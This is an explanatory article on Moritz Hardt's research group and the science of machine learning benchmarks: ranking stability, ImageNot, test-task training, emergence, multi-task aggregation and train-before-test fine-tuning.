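# The science of AI benchmarks at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems: Moritz Hardt's group on how evaluation misleads

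## What benchmarks are for, and why Hardt trusts rankings more than scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Researchers usually accept a new machine learning method because it beats earlier ones on a benchmark, and companies quote benchmark results to shareholders. The Social Foundations of Computation department at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, Germany, studies when those results can be trusted. Its director, Moritz Hardt, is an honorary professor at the University of Tübingen and has co-written textbooks on machine learning and on fairness. His central claim is that a benchmark's ranking of models is far more reliable than the scores themselves.

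### Training, testing and two common benchmarks

A machine learning model is a large mathematical function. A computer adjusts its settings, called parameters, until the function gives good answers on a set of examples. Good answers on those same examples prove little, since the model may have memorised them. Researchers therefore train the model on one part of their data and test the finished model on the rest, called the test set. If the test examples are a random sample and played no part in building the model, its accuracy on them (the share it gets right) is a fair estimate of its accuracy on new examples of the same kind.

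Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, they train a model to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has not been tuned to follow instructions. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers fine-tune a base model on requests paired with good responses to make an instruction-tuned model, such as the public chatbots.

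Two benchmarks recur in the department's work on language models. MMLU has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, each with four options, across dozens of subjects. GSM8K has grade-school math word problems that take several steps of arithmetic and have a single number as the answer.

### A rule that everyone broke

Hardt makes the case for rankings in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, which also appeared in SIAM News, a publication for applied mathematicians. The essay starts with statistical theory, which prescribed locking the test set in a vault because every look at a test score leaks a little information. A researcher who adjusts a model, checks the score and adjusts again may end up with a model that suits the quirks of the test questions, and its score then no longer estimates its accuracy in general.

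Machine learning researchers did the opposite. They put test sets on the internet and used them over and over. More than 15,000 published papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs, trucks and ships. That count excludes the unreported trials behind each paper. Yet the field advanced. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes that dominated research on image recognition in the 2010s, the best reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He also admits that their success is an observation made in hindsight, which does not by itself explain anything.

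Hardt's explanation draws on *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), in which Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new ImageNet test set using the original procedure and ran existing models on it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed. On an easier version of the new test set, where accuracy fell by at most one point, none of the top 13 models moved more than one place. Newer models lost less accuracy than older ones, the opposite of what overfitting from repeated use of the original test set should produce. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images. Hardt concludes that rankings are "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks".

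Hardt (2024) presented the stability of rankings at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in *The emerging science of benchmarks*, as one of several findings that contradict conventional wisdom. Hardt (2026) treated the subject in full in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a 376-page book that Princeton University Press published on 6 October 2026. The early chapters cover populations and predictions, detecting differences, the holdout method (the split into training and test data), and test set reuse. The next three compare machine learning with the replication crisis in the empirical sciences, covering scientific crisis, replication in machine learning, and forces against crisis. After a chapter on labelling and annotation, the remaining chapters cover generative models, evaluating language models, the problem of aggregation, models that change the data they are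 tested on, and evaluation at the frontier.

In the chapter on forces against crisis, Hardt credits the research community's habits more than its statistics with keeping benchmarks usable. One habit is to care only about results that beat the previous best. Hardt had a mathematical reason to think this helps. In 2015, he and Avrim Blum showed that reuse does less damage to a leaderboard if it reveals a new score only when that score is substantially better than the last record.

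### ImageNot

Recht's new test set used the same classes, photo source and labelling procedure as the original, and the models tested had all been trained on ImageNet. The stable ranking might therefore be specific to ImageNet. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested whether the ranking would hold on a dataset as different from ImageNet as they could make it. This was a test of the ranking's external validity, the degree to which a result on one benchmark holds on other data or tasks.

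ImageNot matches ImageNet only in scale, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each. Salaudeen and Hardt drew the images from LAION-5B, a public collection of more than five billion captioned web images. They took the classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by meaning, and removed every noun that belonged to an ImageNet class. To fill each class, they compared captions with the noun's dictionary definition and kept the closest matches. They made the comparison with RoBERTa, a text-only language model that had never been trained on ImageNet, so it could not favour pictures in ImageNet's style. Nobody checked the labels by hand, and many are wrong. The two datasets look so different that a network trained to tell them apart succeeded 97% of the time.

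Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine network designs, or architectures, from scratch on ImageNot. These ranged from AlexNet, whose victory in 2012 began the deep learning boom, through VGG, Inception, ResNet, DenseNet, MobileNet and EfficientNet to Vision Transformers and ConvNeXt. Because the researchers knew which order they hoped to see, they fixed the rules in advance. Every architecture got the same tuning budget, and they widened the search for settings only if a model failed to train at all.

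The nine models ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet, although their accuracies ranged from 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from roughly 40% to 60% on ImageNot. Their relative improvements were also similar. When Salaudeen and Hardt divided each model's accuracy by AlexNet's, the figures for the two datasets fell almost on a straight line, with a slope of 1.01 and a correlation of 0.99. They suggest that the field would have recognised the same advances if it had spent the decade on ImageNot.

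This is strong evidence about big improvements but weaker evidence about small ones. The nine architectures are milestones spread over a decade, with a gap of 28 points between first and last, so their order is hard to disturb. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained on CIFAR-10, the error bars of most of the best models overlapped. They also discuss an earlier study by Simon Kornblith and colleagues, which found that rankings did not replicate cleanly on some smaller and older image collections. Chance in training can also affect rankings. *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, a 2019 study, found that eight architectures changed places a great deal on a simple digit-recognition task when only the random starting point of training changed, though the order was steadier on a harder image task.

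All nine architectures in the ImageNot experiment had already succeeded on ImageNet. The experiment therefore supports the claim that ImageNet ranked its successful architectures correctly. It cannot detect a design that researchers dropped for doing badly on ImageNet but that might have done well on other data.

### Cheap labels and moving targets

If a benchmark is meant to rank models, some standard advice about building one is wrong. Designers usually ask several people to label each test item and take a majority vote, because individual annotators make mistakes. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that, with a large enough budget, collecting one label each for more items gives a higher chance of identifying the better of two classifiers on a yes-or-no task.

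In a simplified version of the argument, annotators are right with probability q, which is above one half, and the better classifier leads by a margin ε in true accuracy. On the noisy test set, its expected lead shrinks to (2q − 1)ε. Taking a majority vote of three labels per item enlarges that lead by a factor of 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is never more than 1.5 and is 1.32 when annotators are right 80% of the time. Spending the same labels on three times as many items cuts the random error by a factor of √3, about 1.73, which helps more than the vote does. This calculation only compares bounds on the chance of error, so the theorem itself needs sharper tools from probability theory, and it holds only for sufficiently large budgets. Dorner and Hardt conjecture that it also holds for small ones, after a numerical search over nearly five billion configurations found no counterexample.

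The result fails if the annotators' errors systematically favour the worse classifier, if voting improves the labels most where that helps the better one, or if unlabelled items are expensive. It also applies only to test sets, not to labelling training data. But it shows that a ranking can be right even when the scores are wrong. With labels that are 80% correct, a perfect classifier scores 80%, which is useless as a measure of its ability, but it still ranks above a worse rival. According to the department's research summary, *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), the success of ImageNot's messy labels inspired this work.

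A second piece of advice is to keep updating the test. Fixed benchmarks become less useful as models approach full marks, so the platform *Dynabench* (2021) and similar projects collect data in rounds: annotators look for examples the current model gets wrong, builders train a new model with those examples included, and the annotators start again. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) worked out how much this can achieve under two generous assumptions: annotators find all of a model's mistakes, and builders always get within a small error ε of the best possible model on whatever data they are given.

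The early rounds reduce the error. The first model is wrong on a share ε of cases. Those mistakes make up half of the second round's data, and the second model, with error ε on the whole mixture, can repeat at most a share 2ε of them. Both models are therefore wrong together on no more than 2ε² of all cases, or half a percent if ε is 5%. A majority vote of three such models has an error of the order of ε². After that, further improvement is not guaranteed. As the data combines mistakes from more rounds, each round's share becomes so small that a model can get all of it wrong and still stay within the permitted error. Later models can then fail on cases that earlier ones had right. Shirali and colleagues proved that for any number of rounds there are situations in which the error never falls below ε²/8. Wrong labels make the problem worse because no model can get them consistently right, so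 they accumulate in the benchmark.

A layered design, in which three such three-round benchmarks feed into one another, reduces the error to the order of ε³ but requires nine rounds of annotation. In simulations of the ordinary design on CIFAR-10 and on a language dataset, the error levelled off above zero although a perfect solution existed. Real projects may do better than the worst case, and some will keep improving after the third round, where the proof of progress ends. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) collected real data for 20 rounds and stopped only when performance began to saturate.

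### The case against benchmarks

Many researchers think benchmarking as a whole does harm. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people compete over it, and argue that leaderboards encourage model builders to exploit quirks of the data. They also argue that narrow numerical goals crowd out more original research. In their view, benchmarks reproduce social biases in how they represent people, and disadvantaged workers label the data but get none of the profits. Large companies start with an advantage because they have the most computing power. These criticisms reinforce one another. If a few well-funded institutions supply the tests that everyone must pass, they also influence which questions researchers ask.

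Hardt lists these objections in his essay and answers, "All of this is true." He says he finds the point about industry's advantage especially persuasive. He defends only the narrower claim that benchmarks have yielded real knowledge about which methods are better. The replication evidence partly answers the Goodhart objection, since models that had merely exploited ImageNet's quirks should have fallen in the rankings on ImageNot. It doesn't address the objections about labour or power. Salaudeen and Hardt acknowledge that doing without annotators doesn't settle the ethical problem either. Other researchers had found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, and Salaudeen and Hardt filtered ImageNot by software without inspecting every image.

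Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) object to the ranking claim itself in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. They borrow the idea of construct validity from psychology, where it concerns whether a test supports conclusions about the trait it is meant to measure. They distinguish between inferring that a ranking will hold on other datasets and drawing a conclusion about the task in general, such as recognising images. The second step needs its own evidence that the questions, data and scoring represent the task. For example, two school exams can rank pupils in the same order because both reward fast reading, even if neither is a good test of the subject.

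They can find many flaws in ImageNet. About a fifth of its images could reasonably carry more than one label, though each has only one, and more than a tenth of its classes are dog breeds. Under the usual scoring rule, a model gets five guesses per image and receives full marks if one is right, even if the other four have nothing to do with the image. Another group relabelled the images to allow several correct answers, in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020). They found that accuracy on the old labels tracked accuracy on the new ones closely for weaker models but less well for the strongest, so the old test had become less reliable for comparing the best models.

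Even so, Freiesleben and Zezulka accept rankings as good enough for Hardt's purpose, tracking engineering progress on ImageNet. They reject the stronger reading, in which the scores give error rates for image recognition in general. In their other cases, a ranking is either insufficient or unstable. GraphCast, a weather model, beat the leading conventional forecasting system on several standard measures, but it tends to produce blurred forecasts at longer range, and the standard measures penalise missed storms too lightly. An energy company choosing a model needs to know this. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict how children's lives would turn out. All the entries were poor and scored close together, and redrawing the test sample changed the winner for school grades more than half the time. Close scores are hard to rank because, as Hardt's book explains, the number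 of test items needed grows with the inverse square of the difference to be detected, so a gap of one point takes about a hundred times as many items as a gap of ten.

The objection therefore does not refute Hardt's claim, but Salaudeen and Hardt warn against extending their result to benchmarks used to measure what a model is capable of. A stable ranking shows that one model is better than another at something the tests have in common, and identifying what that is takes further argument.

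All this evidence comes from the ImageNet era, when researchers knew what a model had trained on and tested it on one task. Hardt describes three ways language models have changed those conditions: testers don't know or control what was in the training data, a single model is now tested on many tasks at once, and models are beginning to become more capable than the people who grade them.

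## Training on the test task, and what it does to scores and emergence

All nine architectures in the ImageNot experiment learned from the same images, so a higher score pointed to a better design. Language models learn from different data, so one may beat another because its developer prepared it better for the kind of question on the test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) concluded that this preparation explains most of the lead that newer base models had on MMLU and GSM8K over older ones with equal pretraining compute.

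### What counts as training on the test task

Training on the test task means using knowledge of a benchmark's type of task to train a model, without using the test questions. The term covers several common practices. It differs from data contamination, in which the training data includes the test questions themselves. Researchers agree that contamination invalidates a result, but they don't agree on whether training on the test task does.

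The clearest case of training on the test task is including instruction data in pretraining. The developers of Qwen 1.5, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo, three families of openly released models, mixed requests and responses into their base models' training text. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pretraining data to look more like question answering. A less visible case is choosing data by benchmark results. Google and Meta compared data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 on benchmarks before settling on one. Selecting data this way favours whatever text helps with the test, even if nobody adds test-like text on purpose.

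*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study by researchers at Apple, shows roughly how strong the effect of such selection can be. They ranked web documents by their similarity to the training examples of ten standard benchmarks, kept the closest tenth and filtered out text that overlapped with the test sets. Models trained on this selection needed about half as much compute to reach the same benchmark accuracy as models trained on a leading filtered dataset. The gain was partly general, since selecting for 39 other benchmarks also matched or beat the usual filters on the original ten. But selecting for the ten themselves reduced some of the models' broader ability.

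Training on the test task differs from leaking test questions because it can raise a model's score on questions it has never seen in any form. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, researchers pretrained small models on web text with added copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Scores rose with the number of copies, but the models had memorised answers rather than become better at mathematics.

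Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat task training as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Predicting the next word differs from answering questions, and developers are supposed to close that gap. A ban would also be hard to enforce, since testers rarely see the training data and the methods for detecting what a model was trained on work only partly. The researchers compare task training to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers let everyone train at altitude rather than forbidding it. The equivalent for language models is to give every model the same preparation before the test, an approach the department later developed into a general protocol.

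### Newer and older models at equal compute

The main experiment covers 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The researchers compared models that had used similar amounts of pretraining compute, because more compute generally means higher scores. They estimated compute as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (words or fragments of words). Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Llama 3 8B has only 8 billion parameters but trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives a similar total of 7.2 × 10²³.

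The researchers split the models at November 2023, because developers' technical reports began to mention instruction data and similar practices around then. They then fitted this equation to the scores on each benchmark:

A = α max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε

A is the model's accuracy, C is its pretraining compute, and r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% on MMLU and practically zero on GSM8K. The threshold c_e, on the same logarithmic scale as the compute, is the point at which models start to do better than chance, and α is how fast accuracy rises beyond that point. N, which earlier meant the parameter count, here equals 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average lead of newer models at equal compute. ε is random noise.

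Newer models outscored older ones by 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data and tested them again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths problems from two public collections. The gap shrank to half a point on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from zero. Older models gained far more, and some rose from chance accuracy to well above it.

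Moving the cutoff date to September 2023 or January 2024 did not change the result, and 36 instruction-tuned and chat models showed the same pattern with a smaller initial gap. The researchers also divided the models by language. Models trained on both English and Chinese beat mainly English ones by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and this lead also disappeared after equal fine-tuning. The result therefore doesn't depend on dividing the models by date alone, although the two divisions overlap.

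### Recreating the gap

If task training caused the gap, adding it to older models should produce a similar one. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of each of the larger older models on the task data and compared the copies with the originals. The copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, slightly larger gaps than the newer models had shown. Fine-tuning both groups then removed the gap. Separately, a classifier given only a model's compute and GSM8K score distinguished newer models from older ones with 74% accuracy. After the older models were fine-tuned, its accuracy fell to 53%, barely better than chance.

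The second test changed the format of the questions. ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, usually use cloze scoring. The prompt contains the question without the options, and the tester counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. On MMLU, the prompt also lists the four options with their letters, and the model has to pick one. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored all three benchmarks both ways. The table shows the gap between newer and older models at equal compute, in percentage points.

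| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

Only the gaps in the multiple-choice column are statistically significant. Leaked questions can't easily explain this, because a model that had memorised the answers to ARC should benefit under either format. The newer models don't seem to know more about the subjects, but they do seem better at handling lettered options (small models often just choose "A"). The fine-tuning data supports this reading. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) points out that the multiple-choice examples in that data are largely reading comprehension, so they can't have taught the models much of the law or chemistry that MMLU covers.

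GSM8K has no equivalent of the cloze test. Training on 600,000 maths problems may familiarise a model with the answer format, but it may also teach the model multi-step arithmetic. So on GSM8K, the finding that newer models had "trained more on the task" is compatible with their having become better at school mathematics.

### Rankings and progress

Giving every model the same fine-tuning also changed their ranking. Models moved by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU, with maximum shifts of 21 and 16. This is a problem for Hardt's view that rankings are more trustworthy than scores, since a ranking of language models as released partly reflects how much each developer prepared for the test. Before the fine-tuning, the Qwen 1.5 family beat Llama 2 at every level of compute, while every Pythia model (a family trained on a curated collection with little test-like text) scored at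 chance. Afterwards, all three families followed nearly the same curve of score against compute.

Equal fine-tuning also made recent progress look smaller. The researchers measured progress as the area between two curves, one showing the best score among older models at each level of compute and the other showing the best score among all models. After fine-tuning, this area fell from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K. Newer models still had a practical advantage. Llama 3 8B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B and is far cheaper to run.

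### Emergence

Emergence is performance that stays at chance as models grow and then rises sharply past some scale. It worries people who try to forecast AI, because they couldn't predict what a larger model can do from tests on small ones. It appears on both MMLU and GSM8K.

To see what task training does to emergence, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the older models at several points during fine-tuning. At each point they estimated the threshold c_e and also fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of compute. The R² of that line is the share of the variation in accuracy that it accounts for. These are the results for MMLU:

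| Fine-tuning examples | Threshold (operations) | R² of the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

The threshold dropped from roughly the compute of Pythia 6.9B to that of Pythia 410M, a model about one-seventeenth the size. Results on GSM8K were similar. Scores had jumped suddenly largely because small models couldn't handle the task format, which hid a steady improvement. A threshold remains, however, and the two smallest Pythia models fall below it.

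Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues had offered another explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that emergence mostly comes from the choice of metric. If an answer is five tokens long and counts only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right half the time succeeds on 3% of answers, and one that does so 90% of the time succeeds on 59%. Steady improvement per token then looks like a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues recommended metrics that change continuously, such as the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities for the options are from the correct answer.

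On MMLU, performance still improves sharply between 10²² and 10²³ operations when measured by the Brier score, and the same happens on ARC and HellaSwag in multiple-choice form. Under cloze scoring, ARC and HellaSwag show no emergence even when the metric is plain accuracy. The choice of metric therefore can't fully explain the jump on multiple-choice tests. It may still contribute on GSM8K, where a model must produce the exact number and the researchers report no Brier score.

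To forecast how large models will perform, they recommend cloze scoring for tests of knowledge and, for other tests, fine-tuning small models on the task before extrapolating. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Charlie Snell and colleagues also found that fine-tuning makes the jump in performance appear in smaller models. Both results concern abilities for which people have already collected training examples, so they help less with a dangerous ability that nobody has thought to test.

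### How far the causal claim goes

The researchers claim that task training is the main cause of newer models' higher scores. They can't observe how much a model received, so they assume that fine-tuning brings every model to the same level of task training. Any lead that newer models keep after fine-tuning is then the direct effect of being newer, and the part of the lead that fine-tuning removes is the effect of being newer that comes through task training. They estimate that the effect through task training is 7.1 points on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K, both clearly above zero.

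This works only if task training saturates, meaning that more of it eventually stops making a difference, and if the fine-tuning reaches that point. Otherwise, models that had already trained more on the task would keep some of their advantage. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite the older models' success in catching up as evidence of saturation. Without saturation, newer models would normally have stayed ahead, so a failure of this assumption is not the most likely reason for the comparison to miss a real advantage.

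A likelier problem is that the fine-tuning could have damaged the newer models. Accuracy did fall at first for several of them, including Llama 3 8B and the Qwen 2 models, and the researchers had to retrain these with a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments at each step). They then gave every newer model the learning rate that worked best for it on MMLU, without changing the older models' rates. The estimated gap between newer and older models moved only from −0.5 to +0.5 points.

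The imprecision of the estimates is a bigger limitation. The estimated direct effect on MMLU is −0.4 points with a standard error of 0.9, so a real advantage of more than about 1.5 points is unlikely. On GSM8K the estimate is zero, but its standard error is 3.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 6 points either way. That means up to a third of the newer models' original 19-point lead could have come from something other than task training.

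Results on five harder benchmarks are also mixed. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had chosen these for a new leaderboard partly to avoid contamination. Newer models led on all five before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the gap closed completely on MuSR, which sets reasoning problems in long stories, and on GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark whose test set is not freely accessible. The GPQA result is good evidence that keeping test questions secret does not prevent task training. On BBH, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the gap fell by 40% and was no longer significant. It remained significant on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where it fell by only 19%, to 2.4 points, and on MATH Level 5, the hardest MATH problems, where it fell by 33%.

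The researchers suggest that their fine-tuning data was a poor match for these two tests. MMLU Pro has ten options per question, while most of the fine-tuning questions had four, and MATH answers contain far more mathematical notation than the practice problems. When they cut MMLU Pro to four options, the gap after fine-tuning was 1.6 points and no longer significant. This is only weak support for their explanation, because two-thirds of the gap remained and they ran no similar test for MATH. Newer models may simply have been better at hard mathematics.

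### Near-duplicates and later models

The 56 models date from March 2021 to June 2024. Research on later models has made the distinction between task training and contamination less clear, and has confirmed the main finding in some areas but not all.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. For a test question about writing a program to flatten a nested list, the training data contains another program that does the same thing. They call training on such items soft contamination. In a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all the data from later stages, they found duplicates for every question in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in a test set from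 CodeForces, a site for competitive programmers. No standard decontamination filter caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on artificial duplicates of half the questions in MuSR. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and the gain was as large on questions without duplicates as on those with them. Training on text merely similar to the questions barely helped. Scores on a related set of detective puzzles didn't change, though Olmo 3 had scored close to chance on those before the fine-tuning. The effect varied by benchmark. Duplicates of MBPP questions also raised scores on a different programming test by 12 points, while duplicates of logic puzzles had no effect or lowered scores.

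In a more realistic trial, the researchers trained Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 on 10,000 examples that included four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR questions, half of the benchmark. Accuracy on the other half was 10 to 11 points higher than after training without duplicates, though for Olmo 3 part of the difference arose because the model trained on clean data got worse. The researchers had found no natural duplicates of MuSR questions, so they estimated the number to add per question from MBPP. Because they duplicated 125 questions at once, a twentieth of the training data consisted of duplicates from a single benchmark.

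Training on the test task would produce gains like these on questions without duplicates. A model trained on a few hundred reworded questions can learn both particular answers and how to solve that kind of problem, so even a perfect filter for leaked questions would not make scores comparable.

Wang and Heckel compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math with versions that other groups had trained further for mathematical reasoning and reported as much better. In the published results, the versions with 7 billion parameters led the base model by 27 points on average. Wang and Heckel then briefly trained every model on the benchmark's questions in the same way, using one correct answer and, for the other questions, only the majority vote of the model's own attempts. After this training, the average lead almost vanished. The original scores came from different papers, so differences in testing may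 account for some of the 27 points. One version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead throughout. It had been trained on the outputs of a much stronger model, which suggests that this kind of training adds more than familiarity with the test.

They also found a weakness in the original method. When they fine-tuned one small model on four different sets of 1,000 reasoning examples, its accuracy on a set of MATH problems varied by more than 16 points. The size of any gap that remains on reasoning tasks after equal fine-tuning may therefore depend heavily on the data the tester chooses.

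The broadest later evidence comes from *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which analysed some 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026. For each level of pretraining compute, it estimated a score that only the top 2% of instruction-tuned and otherwise adapted models exceed. Between mid-2024 and early 2025, this ceiling hardly moved on MMLU Pro, GPQA, BBH and MuSR. That fits the claim that compute largely determines what a model can reach once its developers have prepared it well. However, the earliest group of models runs to June 2024, so it includes models from before and after the November 2023 cutoff. On MATH Level 5 the ceiling kept rising. Zhang and colleagues did not give the models equal fine-tuning, so the rise could reflect better mathematical ability, more practice on similar problems, or both.

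## Ranking models across many benchmarks, and preparing them equally first

ImageNet produced a single ranking of models, which held up on new data. Developers now test a language model on dozens of tasks, and the ranking changes from task to task, so naming the best model requires combining many rankings into one. Hardt's group found that the combined ranking becomes unstable when the individual rankings differ a lot. The group proposes training every model on each task before testing it, which makes the rankings more alike.

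### Tasks as voters

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) treat a multi-task benchmark as an election. The tasks are the voters, the models are the candidates, and the benchmark's designers choose the voting rule. Some benchmarks, including MMLU, average each model's scores across tasks. Others, such as HELM, a large suite from Stanford University, use only the order of the models on each task. HELM ranks models by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons a model wins against other models across all tasks.

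With a rule of this second kind, adding a weak model can change which strong model comes first. Suppose a benchmark has five tasks and gives a model one point for every rival it beats on each task. A beats B on three tasks and loses to B on two, so A wins by 3 to 2. Now add a weak model, C, so that the order is A, B, C on the first three tasks and B, C, A on the other two. On each task, first place now earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0. A gets 6 points from its three wins and none from the other tasks. B gets 3 points from its second places and 4 from its two wins, so B now beats A by 7 to 6. A still beats B on the same three tasks, and C comes last with 2 points.

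A different formula would not remove the problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that every voting rule based on rankings has some such defect, and Zhang and Hardt restate his theorem for benchmarks. With at least three tasks and three models, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It gives a result for every possible set of task rankings.
- If one model beats another on every task, it also ranks higher overall.
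- No single task determines the overall ranking by itself.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each task.

Win rates violate the last condition. But the theorem assumes that the tasks could rank the models in any order, so the conflict may never arise if the tasks rank them in mostly the same order.

Arrow's theorem doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice or cover benchmarks that average scores. Zhang and Hardt therefore measured two properties of existing benchmarks. Diversity is how much the task rankings differ, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for rankings with nothing in common. Sensitivity is how far the overall ranking can move after a change that should not matter. For eleven benchmarks that use win rates, they took the top fifth of the models and searched for the set of weaker models whose addition would reorder them most. For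 seven benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some of the correct answers in each task with random ones, which moves every model's score towards chance. The expected order of the models on that task stays the same, but the task has less influence on the average.

More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. Diversity correlated with the share of model pairs that changed order, at 0.96 among benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 among those that use win rates. An early Hugging Face leaderboard, which mixed common sense, mathematics and science questions, had a diversity of 0.82, and the search could reverse 54% of its model pairs. GLUE, an older collection of similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.16, and the search reversed 11%. On more than half of the win-rate benchmarks, adding weaker models could move a leading model by at least half the length of the ranking. Social Foundations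 of Computation's free software package, *BenchBench* (2024), calculates both measures for other benchmarks.

These figures describe worst cases. In the benchmarks that average scores, the search could randomise 99% of a task's answers. That almost removes the task, so many people would not call the change irrelevant. Adding weak models is more realistic, since leaderboards gain entries all the time. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) reports a similar weakness in leaderboards that rank models by people's votes between pairs of responses. Adding ten copies of a carefully chosen model usually lifted another model by one to seven places, and in one case from 19th to 4th.

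A designer can make a ranking stable by choosing tasks that rank models similarly, but then the extra tasks add little information. If tasks disagree partly because the models were prepared unequally, preparing the models equally should reduce the disagreement without removing any tasks.

### Train-before-test

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied equal fine-tuning on a large scale in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. The group already knew that it removed most of newer models' lead over older ones on two benchmarks. They now asked whether it would also make different benchmarks rank models similarly.

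The researchers chose 24 benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples each. Most were multiple-choice, and they covered language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, mathematics and medicine. The researchers took 61 models from six families, both base and instruction-tuned, with at most 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, on up to 50,000 examples from that benchmark's training set. They tried three learning rates, training for five passes through the examples at each, and kept the version that did best on a separate validation set. This produced 61 × 24 = 1,464 fine-tuned models, which they tested on questions held back from training. They also tested the models as released, which they call direct evaluation.

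They compared benchmarks using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, reversed rankings −1, and unrelated rankings about 0. The average τ over all 276 pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 under direct evaluation to 0.76 under train-before-test. If there are no ties, two benchmarks on average ordered 76% of model pairs alike before fine-tuning and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs.

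| Average Kendall's τ | Direct evaluation | Train-before-test |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) with the other benchmarks | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Language-understanding benchmarks with one another | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| The two mathematics benchmarks with each other | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Perplexity on recent text with the benchmarks | 0.48 | 0.74 |

Models' different talents don't easily explain why benchmarks disagree under direct evaluation, because agreement is low even within a single subject. GSM8K and MathQA both test school mathematics, yet their rankings of the released models agreed only slightly more than those of two benchmarks picked at random.

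Two features of the design may have raised the agreement. The researchers left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for instance because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve, and the method may work worst on those. The models also ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so many pairs were far apart in ability and easy to order. The experiment is less informative about models of similar strength, which are the ones people usually have to choose between.

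### Perplexity and the single factor

The last row of the table concerns perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Pretraining aims to lower perplexity, so a model with lower perplexity ought to be better at other tasks too, but the connection had looked weak for released models.

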